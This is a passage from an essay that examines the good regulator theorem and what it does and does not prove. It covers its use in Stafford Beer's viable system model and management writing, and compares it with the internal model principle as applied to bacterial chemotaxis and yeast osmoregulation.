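With the theorem's conditions restored, the claim would be that a brain's actions are a function of the relevant state of its surroundings if the brain can see that whole state, makes the outcome as predictable as possible and never acts with needless randomness. This follows from the theorem, but it doesn't give neurophysiologists the "modes of brain operation" that Conant and Ashby promised them to look for, because a brain with a detailed map of its surroundings and a brain with only reflexes could both satisfy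 it.

### The room thermostat

Harwood's 2024 explainer introduced the theorem with a thermostat. S was the random outdoor temperature, R was the heating or cooling the thermostat applied after measuring S, and Z was the resulting room temperature. Richard Kennaway, who often writes about control systems on LessWrong, objected that an ordinary thermostat senses Z, not S, and compares it with the dial setting. No arrow runs from S to R, so Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't cover the thermostat or any other control system that senses the variable it controls.

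Harwood answered that the diagram showed a single step in time. Causal diagrams of this kind cannot contain loops, but you can chain copies together, with the room's temperature at successive moments along one row and the controller's state along another. Kennaway was unpersuaded, replying that a room thermostat has no time steps and that if the diagrams cannot contain loops, that is a fault in the diagrams. Another reader noted that even the chained version should have an arrow from each outcome to the next action, and still none from S to R.

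Another reader thought the time steps were harmless because heat takes about a minute to reach the sensor. This reader added that the theorem is about optimal control, which the usual feedback controllers do not generally achieve. Kennaway had already pointed to the devices engineers use for precise temperature control, which sense only the temperature and respond to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Kennaway found no sign of a model in these devices or in the usual methods for tuning them, which inject test signals and adjust the settings according to the results.

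Kennaway also complained, under Harwood's follow-up post, that the regulator could not see the outcome it was regulating. Harwood replied that S is defined as the regulator's input. It could be the initial state of a system whose final state is Z, and a regulator that knew S and the system's dynamics could predict the outcome without seeing it. Harwood granted that the theorem was probably "pretty useless for most practical applications of control theory", but was interested in it as part of a theory of agents. Kennaway answered that an agent using whatever means it has to reach a goal is practically the definition of a control system.

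Kennaway is right about the 1970 proof. If S is the weather, a thermostat's action is not even a function of S, because the heater may be on or off at the same outdoor temperature, depending on whether the room is warming up or cooling down.

Harwood's chain also allows S to be the state of the room a moment ago. A typical thermostat switches on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so between the two its action also depends on the position of the switch. Once S includes that position, the action is a function of S. But this is equally true of a thermostat wired backwards, which heats a warm room and not a cold one, so the function claim holds whether or not the thermostat regulates well. Wentworth likewise remarks that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control.

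Some people see an implicit model in the thermostat, since switching on the heat in a cold room makes sense only if heaters warm rooms. Kennaway replies that this knowledge was in the engineers and is not in the thermostat, and that the same thermostat works in many different rooms. A commenter trained in control engineering countered that this is true only of slow, well-behaved systems, and that a controller that had to warm the room quickly would need a model. That may well be true of some controllers, but one would have to examine them to find out.

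*From Maps to Metabolism* accepts that regulation requires internal models and that a thermostat "contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense". If "model" means a function, the backwards thermostat has one too, and if it means an internal representation, the theorem does not support the claim. The paper argues that being a good regulator does not make a machine conscious. It could argue this without conceding anything about models, so it does not need the citation.

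### Words that give a stronger claim away

The most common sign that an author is claiming more than the theorem proves is the word "contains" where Conant and Ashby wrote "is". "Contains" implies that some part of the regulator is the model, and the theorem does not show that such a part exists. "Has", "internal" and "embody" often imply the same thing.

An error is easier to miss when a claim replaces "simplest optimal" with "any" or "every". Ruffini summarises the theorem as showing that, under certain conditions, "any optimal controller must embody a model", but regulator C is an exception. Ruffini does add that the theorem has been proved only in limited settings.

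Words such as "accurate", "faithful" and "match" imply a good likeness, but the theorem establishes only *some mapping*. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) write that the theorem identifies when a regulator "can match the dynamical behavior of a system", and they refer to one-to-one mappings that provide a reduced representation. But the theorem doesn't include dynamics. A one-to-one mapping also keeps distinct elements distinct, so the reduction would have to come from elsewhere, such as a coarser choice of S.

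The verbs also affect what is being claimed. Thobani quotes Seligman and colleagues as writing that for the brain to be a good regulator it "must build and use a model". "Build" brings in the model-building claim, and "use" brings in the internal-model claim.

Loose wording is a reason to check a claim more closely, but not enough to reject it. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) introduces the theorem too strongly, as showing that effective controllers "must internally model their environment", but does not rely on that wording. The next sentence restricts the theorem to regulators that are "maximally simple among all optimal regulators", and the paper later notes that agents with memory and a partial view of their surroundings violate the original assumptions. For such agents, it uses the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, in which the model is an observer's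 interpretation.

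## Stafford Beer's viable system model and later management writing

Management writers usually cite the theorem alongside Beer's viable system model, an account of what any organisation needs in order to survive. Beer held that the people who run a firm must have a model of it, but he gave his own reasons and left the theorem out of the rules and references he published with the viable system model. Later writers added the theorem, sometimes as the quality claim.

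### The five systems

Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, traces the idea to 1947, when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 young soldiers. None of them could read, and a psychiatrist had graded them all as psychopathological personalities, yet visitors found the unit extraordinary as an organic whole. Beer later controlled production in a steelworks and began to suspect that people, groups and firms all keep going in the same way. He spent thirty years working out what makes a system *viable*, meaning capable of independent existence.

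Beer's model has five functions, which he called Systems One to Five. In the 1990s he explained them with everyday examples in a recorded seminar, also titled *The Viable System Model*.

| System | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | does what the organisation exists to do | classes in a school, divisions of a company |
| Two | stops the parts of System One from getting in one another's way | a school timetable, stock control |
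| Three | manages the operations as a whole, here and now | dividing money between departments, audits |
| Four | looks outward and ahead | market research, corporate planning |
| Five | balances Three against Four and settles the organisation's identity | the senior management of a firm |

In a steelworks with only System One, departments would soon clash. One department might ask the department before it for a steady ten tonnes of metal an hour, but the earlier department has others to supply and offers to deliver it all on Friday afternoon. System Two prevents such clashes with a shared plan that people accept as a service, much as teachers accept a school timetable. Beer said he had never met a teacher who felt victimised by one.

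The managers in System Three see all the departments at once, which nobody within a single department can do. They may close a profitable department because the same money would earn more elsewhere.

A firm can do all of this well and still fail. Beer's example was a maker of whips for horse-drawn buggies. The firm improves its machines and leather and cuts its costs, but cannot understand why it is losing money, because nobody there has noticed that people are buying cars. System Four's job is to notice such changes. System Five then has to divide money, time and talent between running the present business and preparing for the next one.

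In the workbook *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), Beer warns readers not to treat the five systems as boxes on an organisation chart, because senior managers are all involved in Systems Three, Four and Five. Each part of System One is itself a viable system with five systems of its own, so the pattern repeats at every scale. Beer called this *recursion*. At the lowest levels the functions can be modest. Beer joked that in a Lancashire weaving shed, System Four is the boss who takes a bath once a month and has a good idea. A full study of a corporation with six divisions of six companies each would need one chart for the corporation, six for the divisions and 36 for the companies.

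Beer connected the five systems through Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he thought as important to management as Newton's laws are to physics. A market produces far more situations than a firm has responses for, and a firm's operations produce more than its managers can attend to. So the firm has to reduce the variety that reaches its managers or amplify the effect of what they do. One of Beer's favourite examples of an amplifier was the rule of the road, a single instruction to keep left that regulates a great deal of traffic without anyone having to know where each driver is going.

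### Why System Four needs a model

Beer based his account in *Brain of the Firm* (1972, enlarged in 1981) on the human nervous system. He writes that System Four "must contain a model – some model – of the corporation". He reasons that every firm has some set of activities that informs its top decisions, so every firm has a System Four, whatever people call it. If those activities contained no model, the senior managers "would have no idea what sort of firm they were running". Their idea of the firm is the model, he adds, though it may be scattered around the firm in pieces and nobody may think of it as a model.

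This is a very modest claim about internal models. It applies to bad managers as much as to good ones, since a manager with a badly mistaken idea of the firm still has an idea of it. The claim follows from managers having beliefs about their firm, so it doesn't need a proof about entropy.

Beer also writes that the firm's account of the outside world must agree with that world "to a significant extent", or the firm is hallucinating. To maintain this agreement, managers must keep abandoning and revising their plans as news comes in.

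Beer also shows how one model can be better than another. Advisers often draw a new subsidiary as a flow from left to right, in which capital goes in, earnings come out and the firm reinvests part of them. Because the reinvested money runs off the right-hand edge of the page, the advisers have to draw a second picture for the next period and a third once the business has settled down. Beer replaces all three with one feedback loop that returns the reinvested money to the input, so the same diagram works for a new firm and a mature one.

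A richer version, which Beer took from his colleague Ronald Anderton, has five quantities for managers to consider. Three are spending on improving existing products, inventing new ones and working more efficiently. The other two are how quickly the market responds and how much the firm can borrow. Anderton ran several versions on computers and concluded that a firm's efforts to protect its earnings and its efforts to match its products to the market interfere with each other, which makes the firm less stable, and that managers mostly fail to recognise this. Beer said this explained much that had puzzled him in real businesses. If Anderton was right, managers could learn from the model what they would otherwise learn only by getting into difficulty.

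Beer wanted to put such models in a control room, like the operations rooms of the Second World War. One wall would show the current state of the firm, another its past and a third its likely future. The fourth would be a working model with a knob for each variable, so that managers could try a decision and see its projected effects over ten years. He estimated that the hardware would cost around £10,000. He predicted that a rigorous model, conveniently displayed, would improve the performance of senior management at least tenfold.

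That prediction implies that the quality of the model severely limits the quality of management, which is a much stronger claim than that managers have some idea of their firm. Even if Beer had cited Conant and Ashby's proof, it could not have supported the prediction, because it contains no measure of how good a model is.

In 1971 the Chilean government invited Beer to apply his ideas to the national economy, in a project called Cybersyn that lasted until the military coup of 1973. Beer later said that the basic success "was due more to organizing structural variety than to anything else", and considered whether the computers and the futuristic operations room had therefore been "merely frills". He decided that they were not, because a government has to respond as fast as events unfold and the usual administrative systems are too slow. Variety and speed are both features of how a government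 responds, and neither depends on how accurately its officials could model the economy.

Beer's theory also includes regulation that works without anyone understanding what has gone wrong. He called signals of pain and pleasure *algedonic*, and gave them their own channels so that they would not get lost in ordinary reporting. His glossary gives the example of a fail-safe device that switches off a whole plant when some critical quantity goes too high, "without knowing why it has happened". The device protects the plant even though it contains no account of how the plant works.

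### The foundations Beer names

The first edition of *Brain of the Firm* came out two years after the theorem was published, so Beer could have used the theorem in it. In the expanded 1981 edition, he lists books by Ashby but not the 1970 paper on the theorem. The paper is also missing from the references in his 1985 workbook.

Beer's 1989 retrospective is better evidence, because in it he explains where the model came from. He derives it from requisite variety and from Sommerhoff's idea that a single disturbance can shape both the circumstances and the response to them. He also reprints the rules for viable systems from *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), in which he had rebuilt the model from first principles. They are two aphorisms, four principles, one theorem, three axioms and one law. The theorem is recursion: every viable system contains a viable system and is contained in another. Most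 of the other rules compare amounts of variety. For instance, a channel between managers and operations must be able to carry more relevant information in a given time than the sender produces.

None of these rules requires a regulator to be or contain a model. One of the aphorisms even counts against such a requirement, since it holds that one can understand what a black box does without looking inside. This is close to the approach of the 1970 proof, which describes a regulator only by its behaviour. That approach does not help show that good regulators have models inside them.

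In the seminar, Beer also explained all five systems without mentioning the theorem, and he used requisite variety to find faults. In one example, a steelworks tries to save money by giving its production planning to three people with a planning board and no computers. Beer expects this to fail because they can't produce enough different responses.

A missing reference is weak evidence on its own, particularly because Beer cited other people's work so casually. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) quotes a review by the systems theorist Peter Checkland, who called *The Heart of Enterprise* "inadequately referenced" and complained that Beer assumed his position instead of arguing for it. Beer may well have mentioned the theorem elsewhere. But he wrote the rules to state what a viable system needs, and careless referencing would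 not explain why he left the theorem out of them.

### How the theorem entered the management literature

By 1984, Barry Clemson and Allenna Leonard had included the theorem among the 22 laws, principles and theorems they collected in *What is Management Cybernetics?*. They list it eighteenth, just after requisite variety, as the "Conant-Ashby theorem", and state it by repeating the title of the 1970 paper. Berrisford (2020) reviews each of the 22 in *Clemson's ideas*.

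That entry repeats the claim in the paper's title, which matches the theorem once it is narrowed. The missing qualifications could have been added without harming the list, but a manager who read the narrower version might wonder how to use it.

The list also becomes inconsistent if one reads "model" too strongly. The second law is that nobody can know any system completely. If a manager's model consists of what the manager knows, and must be isomorphic with the firm, as Conant and Ashby wrote of regulators in their abstract, then no manager could be a good regulator. The two laws can both hold only if a good manager's model may leave things out.

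Clemson reports Ern Reynolds's suggestion that readers replace the word "system" in each law with the name of their own organisation. For a bakery, the eighteenth law would become "Every good regulator of the bakery must be a model of the bakery". Berrisford objects to this reading because one business can contain many systems. One observer may be interested in a bakery's cash, another in its hygiene and a third in whether the bread rises. Berrisford sees no prospect of capturing all the describable variables of a company like IBM in one system. The same objection applies to the theorem, because the regulator's action cannot be a function of the system S until someone chooses the variables that define S.

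Berrisford takes the eighteenth law as a foundation, but changes it to say that a regulator "has a model, or has access to a model" of what it controls. One example is a business database, which holds records of customers and orders that people use to manage them. This is a looser form of the internal-model claim, since the model may be outside the regulator. Berrisford adds a version of the quality claim, that the richer the model, the better an animal, machine or business can adapt to change. The 1970 proof does not support either of these stronger readings. Berrisford also makes a more careful point, that a regulator needs to model only the variables it is trying to control, so a richer model that describes other things would be no use to it.

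Some practitioners treat the theorem as part of the logic of the viable system model. They take it to mean that people can manage an organisation only as well as their model of it allows. Managers usually use the organisation chart as their model, but it shows who answers to whom and leaves out what the organisation does, how its parts coordinate and how it adapts. The viable system model covers all of these, so these practitioners recommend it as the better model.

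The complaint about charts is fair, and Beer made it without the theorem when he called the usual chart a means of blaming people in the seminar. But the practitioners' argument depends on the quality claim, which fails even in the three-state example, where a computer regulated perfectly with six of its nine entries wrong.

The theorem and the recommendation also use "model" in different senses. In the theorem, the regulator's own actions are the model, because they are a function of the system's state. The viable system model is a general scheme that an analyst applies to a firm. Beer says that any organism or organisation that can maintain its identity independently has the five systems, so by his account many firms are viable without anyone in them having heard of him. Even a proof that every good manager has an internal model would therefore not show that managers need the viable system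 model.

Beer's own method of modelling allowed for very different models of the same thing. He explains that accountants often cost a factory's production as if its three shifts were identical. This leaves them with a third as much to record, but they can no longer tell from the costings which shift did badly. Whether the simplification is acceptable depends on the question they want to answer. He also recalls Ashby saying that the Rock of Gibraltar makes a good model of the brain if you care only that both take up space and last for some time. If "model" is used that broadly, every good regulator is a model of its system, but so are bad regulators and most unrelated objects.

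Managers have an ordinary reason to build models, and it does not depend on any theorem. *The Experimental Arche*, a textbook chapter on Ashby's cybernetics, advises anyone who wants to regulate something to model how it behaves and how it reacts to disturbances and to the regulator's own actions. This is sensible advice for someone who doesn't yet know what to do, but it does not imply that a manager who already has a good rule must also have a model.

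The quality claim also fits poorly with at least one reading of Beer. *The science of the unknowable*, a history of his work, interprets all his projects as based on the view that people cannot master a world that keeps surprising them, however much they know. Beer was interested in systems that, like Ashby's homeostat, recover from disturbances nobody has analysed. If an organisation can survive in a similar way, the quality of its managers' model cannot be the only limit on how well it does.

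### Whether a firm meets the theorem's conditions

For the senior management of a firm, R would be the managers' decisions and S the condition of the operations and the market. Z is harder to define. Beer describes successful regulation as holding critical variables within certain limits, and he expects firms to achieve steady profit and growth only in a relative sense. The theorem judges regulation by how little the outcome varies, so a firm that lost exactly the same amount of money every year would count as perfectly regulated.

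People also disagree about what an organisation is for. Beer found that a health system had as many purposes as there were interests involved in it. He thought of Salvador Allende, the president of Chile, as the country's System Five, but Allende told him that System Five was the people. Werner Ulrich, one of the critics Thomas discusses, objected that the viable system model covers how a system stays stable but not where its purposes come from, so it cannot help people choose their goals. The theorem cannot fill this gap, because its proof does not use the set of good outcomes, G.

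Nobody in a firm sees the whole of S. Senior managers see summaries, which Beer thought necessary because the full variety of the operations would overwhelm them. Harwood's extension would fit better here, but it still concerns optimal regulators, and a board of directors is unlikely to be optimal or free of needless randomness.

The theorem also assumes that the frequencies of the states and the rule for outcomes are fixed. Conant and Ashby allow the frequencies to change, but only slowly. System Four exists largely because markets change in ways that nobody has listed in advance, so the theorem applies less well to it than to the other parts of Beer's system, even though System Four is where he asks for a model.

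The theorem fits routine operations much better. A stock-control program may have data on every stock level, follow a fixed rule and be designed to achieve a single measurable outcome. One could properly cite the theorem to justify considering only deterministic rules for such a program, though most programmers would probably do that anyway.

### Two managers

Suppose two managers, Ann and Bill, run similar parcel depots. Each morning, between one and eight vans need drivers, with each number equally likely. The outcome Z is the number of drivers left over, which is negative if there are too few.

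Ann has a poor model of the business. She thinks the number of parcels depends on the weather, but it depends on paydays and sales. She does have one good rule: count the loaded vans at six in the morning and call in one driver for each. She can call in any number from one to eight, so she never has too many or too few drivers, and H(Z) is zero.

Bill has an excellent model of how paydays, sales and holidays affect each customer, and he can predict the next day's number of vans exactly. But his contract with the drivers only allows shifts of four or eight drivers. The best he can do is call four when there are up to four vans and eight when there are more. He then has zero, one, two or three spare drivers, each number on a quarter of the days.

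| | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of why the number of vans varies | poor | excellent |
| Possible actions | 8 | 2 |
| Information about the vans in the action, bits | 3 | 1 |
| H(Z), bits | 0 | 2 |

Both managers satisfy the function claim. Each knows the number of vans before acting, does as well as the available actions allow, and chooses an action that is a function of the number of vans. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Ann to Bill. Requisite variety explains the difference in their results, because Bill has only two responses to eight situations. Teaching Ann about paydays would not improve her result. Bill's forecasts are already perfect, but if he could call in any number of drivers, his outcome entropy would fall from 2 bits to zero.

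Beer put a real case of this kind to Ashby, who was a psychiatrist. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses, since perhaps no two patients have the same symptoms. But Beer could think of only a handful of treatments, among them psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers and surgery. However finely psychiatrists distinguish illnesses, they end up sorting patients into a few groups by treatment. Beer used the case to argue that people can have plenty of variety in their descriptions but lack it in their actions, and it is equally good evidence against the quality claim.

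A defender of the claim that regulation is only as good as the model could reply that Ann's rule is a good model because it captures the only relationship that matters to her job. But this judges the model by how well Ann regulates, which makes the claim true by definition. A consultant could not then use it to predict which of two managers would do better without first seeing how well they did.

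A more serious reply is that Ann's success may not last. If the company started delivering furniture and each van needed two people to do the lifting, her rule would leave her short of workers every morning. She could correct it after a bad day or two, but someone who understood the business might have changed the rule beforehand. If the company were about to switch to self-driving vans, she might need to do something quite different from adjusting the rule, because the work she manages could disappear, as the buggy-whip business did.

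This is a strong argument for System Four, but it concerns changes that the 1970 proof does not cover. Wentworth's repair comes closer to supporting System Four because it applies to a regulator whose task isn't known in advance. A management writer who wanted a theorem behind System Four would do better to start with Wentworth's, but would still have to show that a firm meets its conditions.

### The theorem as a rule of thumb

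One can also defend the citation by arguing that managers do not need a proof and can use the theorem as a heuristic, a reminder to ask people what picture of the organisation they are working from and what it leaves out. Beer took a similar attitude to his own model. He told readers of his workbook that the model had no "correct" interpretation, only more or less useful ones, though he thought a reading could be wrong if it destroyed the model's power to explain viability.

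The theorem's title does seem useful as a reminder. If the buggy-whip maker's directors had asked what their picture of the business left out, they might have thought of cars. In some firms, asking this would show that nobody is doing the work of System Four. Beer says that directors who came up through System Three can then return to the problems they understand, and the organisation becomes like a cat without a higher brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

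A heuristic should be judged by its results, and the evidence here comes mostly from Beer's own recollections. He wrote that an experienced user of the viable system model could find half a dozen causes for concern within about a day, including some that people had deliberately hidden. In the seminar, he said that clients went white and wondered who had leaked the information. He had used the model in steel firms, banks, railways, health services and governments, and others had applied it widely, but he admitted that nobody had kept a systematic archive of the applications. If these stories are accurate, they show that the model's five systems are a good checklist, but not that the theorem helped, since Beer could make the diagnoses without it.

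The reminder can also mislead people. Bill might hear that every good regulator must be a model and spend his budget on even more detailed forecasts when he ought to renegotiate the drivers' contract. A consultant who uses the slogan should also ask what the managers would do differently with a better model. It will not help them until they have another action available.

The viable system model would lose very little if its users stopped citing the theorem. Requisite variety explains why managers need filters, amplifiers and some autonomy for the parts of System One. Someone has to look outward and ahead because the market may change unexpectedly. Beer's claim that System Four contains a model rests on the ordinary fact that managers have some idea of the firm they run. The citation is decorative unless a writer uses it to argue that better models make better managers, and that argument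 needs evidence about managers, such as a comparison of firms with similar powers to act but different models of their business.

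## Systems biology: adaptation, feedback and the internal model principle

Biologists who study how cells hold a quantity steady seldom cite Conant and Ashby. When they need a theorem about models, they usually cite the internal model principle, which the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Suppose a controller cancels every disturbance of a given kind with no long-run error, even when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. By this principle, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances. Unlike Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, the principle concerns the controller's internal structure.

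### Biological papers that cite the theorem

One of the few exceptions is *TEVSER*, a 2026 theory of how living things came to represent themselves. It describes an early organism as a set of independent regulators, each controlling one variable and associated with a model "in accordance with the Good Regulator principle". If "model" meant only a function of the variable, the theorem would support a narrower version of this claim. But the paper combines these models into a "self-representation" of the organism, which requires the internal-model claim. The internal model principle would not justify this step either, because its model is of the disturbance, not the variable that the regulator protects.

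*From Maps to Metabolism* is another paper about organisms that reads the theorem as the internal-model claim.

Ruffini asks how one could tell whether a cell, an organism or an engineered servo runs a model of its world, and compares the 1970 theorem with the internal model principle in a table. Ruffini states the theorem's function claim correctly there, but adds informally that every good regulator "is (contains)" a model, which requires a stronger reading of the theorem.

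Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, open with the 1970 title and call it a "classic slogan". But when discussing bacteria, they describe biology's internal models as "based on the IMP" (internal model principle). Other biologists find models in cells on different grounds. *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* (2011) finds an implicit model in a common pattern of gene regulation because the pattern uses earlier states of the cell to predict later ones.

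The proofs of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle have little in common, and the two results may not share a history either. According to Virgo and colleagues, control theorists took up Conant and Ashby's idea under the name of the internal model principle. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) also traces the principle to "biological cybernetics", but does not cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) doesn't cite it either, and credits the general idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik.

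### What the principle requires

Wonham writes that by the 1930s engineers knew a controller could reduce an error by responding to it, but needed a very strong response to make the error small. If the controller also contained a model of the incoming signal, a moderate response could bring the error to exactly zero.

Once the error is gone, a controller that receives only the error has nothing to respond to, but it must keep producing the signal that offsets the disturbance. It therefore has to generate that signal itself.

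Wonham makes this precise for systems that move from state to state in steps. The disturbance comes from an outside system, the *exosystem*, whose state x changes to α_E(x) at the next step. Let γ(x) be the state of the controller that accompanies x once regulation is perfect, and let α_C be the rule by which the controller then changes. Wonham proves that

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α_E(x)),

and that γ is one-to-one. This is what "copy" means here. It resembles the stronger definition of homomorphism, for machines that change over time, which Conant and Ashby quoted but did not use in their proof.

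This proof assumes error feedback. A companion result assumes perfect regulation that persists despite changes in the system, and shows that the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

### A worked example with a draught

Suppose a room should be at 20 °C, and a draught would cool it to 14 °C if the heater stayed off. Let e be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, d the cooling from the draught and u the warming from the heater, with time in hours:

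de/dt = d − u − e.

A proportional controller sets u = ke, so the room settles at e = d/(1 + k). With d = 6 and k = 5, the room stays 1 degree too cold. Raising k to 59 reduces the error to 0.1 degrees, but no value of k removes it, because the heater would switch off if the error reached zero.

An integral controller adds up the error over time. If the heater's output u changes with the error e according to du/dt = e/4, it can stop changing only when e is zero, and by then u has risen to 6. From that point du/dt = 0, the same law that a constant draught d follows, dd/dt = 0. The principle requires the controller to contain a copy of this law. The value 6 comes from the error that accumulated while the room was cold.

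A cause-controlled regulator could instead measure the draught at the window and set u = d. The table gives the remaining error, in degrees too cold, under three conditions.

| Controller | Constant draught | Constant draught, heater at half strength | Draught that strengthens by 0.5 degrees an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, k = 5 | 1 | 1.7 | grows without limit |
| Integral | 0 | 0 | 2 |
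| Window sensor | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The integral controller compensates for the weak heater by raising u to 12. Its stored value is then twice the draught, so an observer would also need to know the heater's strength to work out the draught from it. The controller can't fully compensate for the strengthening draught, because that draught follows a different law, and an error of 2 degrees remains. A second integrator in series could remove this error if the loop stayed stable.

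### Error control and zero entropy

The integral controller seems to contradict Conant and Ashby, who held that error control cannot bring H(Z) to zero. Suppose eight draughts, of 1 to 8 degrees, are equally likely and each lasts indefinitely. Under proportional control, every draught leaves a different final error, so H(Z) is 3 bits, the same as the draught's entropy, even though the largest error is only 1.3 degrees. Integral control brings every final error to zero, so H(Z) is also zero.

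The disagreement comes from counting different outcomes. When a draught begins, the room cools by an amount that depends on the draught, and this cooling sets the integrator's value. Conant and Ashby count the cooling as part of the outcome, whereas the principle concerns only the error's eventual value. The principle also assumes that the disturbance always follows the same law. If a new draught arrived at random every hour, the room would never settle and H(Z) would stay above zero.

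Conant and Ashby's preference for cause control also depends on their proof's assumption that the rule turning actions and states into outcomes is fixed. The proof therefore doesn't cover a heater that loses half its strength. A regulator that relies on the window sensor works perfectly until that happens, and then leaves the room 3 degrees too cold. Wonham's companion result is that regulation needs error feedback to stay perfect through such changes.

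Animals use both methods, as the cow in the 1970 paper does. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016) notes that physiologists have mapped in detail the error-driven circuits for blood acidity, temperature, glucose and calcium, but suggests these circuits are probably only the lowest layer of a control hierarchy.

### Integral feedback in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, moving towards higher concentrations of an attractive chemical. It swims, tumbles to face a new direction, and swims again. A sudden change in concentration alters how often it tumbles, but the tumbling rate returns to its old value even if the concentration stays at its new level. Biologists call this *perfect adaptation*. It lets the bacterium respond to further changes at any constant background concentration.

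Naama Barkai, Stanislas Leibler and their colleagues had found, in theory and experiments, that this adaptation remains precise even when the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved change dramatically. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained why in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. They showed mathematically that integral feedback is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model, and argued that some form of it is necessary for any robust perfect adaptation. An earlier model by Segel and colleagues lacks this robustness, according to *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems*.

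A simplified version of the Barkai–Leibler model appears in *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* (2025). Let X be the quantity of active receptors, Y the quantity of a regulating protein and s the stimulus. With convenient values for the constants,

dX/dt = Y − 2X + s and dY/dt = 1 − X.

Without a stimulus, X rests at 1 and Y at 2. If the stimulus s jumps to 1, X climbs to about 1.37 and then returns to 1, while Y falls to 1 and stays there. For any constant stimulus below 2, X ends at 1 and Y at 2 − s. One can therefore work out the stimulus from Y but not from X. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) calls such a signal a "memory trace" of the conditions the system has encountered. In this case, the "model" is a single stored quantity, Y, which stays constant while X is at 1.

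Most molecules make poor integrators, because the more of them there are, the faster they break down. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes a way to avoid this, in which the enzymes that destroy a molecule work at full capacity and so remove it at a fixed rate, however much of it there is. If the output controls the molecule's production, the amount of the molecule then reflects the accumulated error.

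The integrator may also be hard to find. *Systems Biology*, a 2013 review, gives the example of a network in which a signal x increases both y and z, while y reduces z. With every rate constant set to 1,

dy/dt = x − y and dz/dt = x − yz.

If x doubles from 2 to 4, y eventually doubles too, and z returns to 1. Neither equation looks like an integrator, but subtracting one from the other gives

d(y − z)/dt = y(z − 1),

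so the difference y − z stops changing exactly when z is back at 1. It rises from 1 to 3 and thereby records the new signal. A biologist who looked for a single molecule that served as the model would not find one.

### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's proof requires dividing the system into a controller and the thing it controls, then checking that regulation survives arbitrary changes to the thing controlled. Both steps are awkward in a cell. Sontag points out that for *E. coli*, the check would include adding arbitrary direct connections between the chemicals outside the cell and the signals to the motor.

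Sontag's 2003 theorem applies to systems whose output returns to zero for every input in some class. Under certain technical conditions, such a system must contain a subsystem that receives only the system's output and can generate every input in that class. For constant inputs, this subsystem is typically an integrator.

An extra condition is necessary because a system whose output is always zero "adapts" to everything and contains no model of anything. Regulator A and the golfer's fixed putter pose the same difficulty for the 1970 title. Sontag excludes such cases by requiring *signal detection*, meaning that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. This condition suits biology better than engineering, because a bacterium has to respond to a change before it adapts, while a car's designer would rather the cruise control never let a hill affect the speed.

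Sontag illustrates the theorem with a model of *E. coli* that has two pools of receptors, those bound to the chemical and those not bound. Binding moves receptors from one pool to the other but leaves their total, B, unchanged, so the chemical doesn't appear in the equation for B. That equation is dB/dt = y, where y is the gap between the receptors' normal and present activity, which makes B the integrator. Sontag adds that the theorem isn't needed here, since the integrator is visible in the equations. He expected the theorem to be more useful for choosing between rival models of a cell, by ruling out those with no internal model.

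### A test in living yeast

Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues used the theory in this way in *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation* (2009). When the water around a yeast cell becomes saltier, the cell loses water and shrinks. A signalling protein called Hog1 then moves into the nucleus, and the cell makes glycerol, which draws water back in. Muzzey and colleagues attached a fluorescent label to Hog1 and filmed the cells in a chamber where the liquid could be changed in under two seconds.

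After a sudden increase in salt, the cells shrank within 20 seconds, and Hog1 in the nucleus peaked by 90 seconds. Cell volume and nuclear Hog1 were back at their starting levels after 25 minutes. Hog1 returned to the same level over a range of salt concentrations, and also when the researchers cut production of the enzyme that activates it, although the response was then weaker. They concluded from the theory that the cell must contain an integrator, citing Yi and Sontag but not Conant and Ashby.

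To find the integrator, they divided the network into four parts, each of which might contain one, giving 16 possible arrangements. When they blocked Hog1's chemical activity with a drug, the cells no longer recovered their volume and Hog1 stayed in the nucleus, so the integrator had to depend on Hog1. The area under the Hog1 curve also grew in proportion to the amount of salt, just as the accumulated error in the draughty room grows by 4 degree-hours for each degree of draught.

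In the most telling experiment, Muzzey and colleagues raised the salt gradually over nearly 45 minutes. A loop with one integrator should have a lasting error while the salt rises, as in the room with the strengthening draught, while two integrators in series should remove it. Neither the cells' volume nor Hog1 adapted until the salt stopped rising, and then both returned to normal. The researchers concluded that the loop has exactly one effective integrator in series. Hog1 had not clearly levelled off during the rise, so it might have adapted eventually, but they estimated that this would have taken more than two hours, by which time the salt would almost certainly have killed the cells.

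The experiment shows that the principle can be used to predict how a cell will fail. In the principle's sense, yeast has a model of constant salt levels but not of steadily rising ones. The experiment does not test whether perfect adaptation requires an integrator, because the researchers took that from the mathematics. They did not identify which reaction does the integrating. When they disabled one candidate, the cells still adapted.

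### The assumptions and the Bayesian reading

Baltieri and colleagues examine which assumptions the principle needs. In the version they study, an environment disturbs a *plant* (the thing being controlled), and a controller acts on the plant. The whole system must eventually reach its target states and stay there. Once it has, the controller must run on its own, without reacting to the plant. Each state of the environment must also correspond to exactly one state of the whole system.

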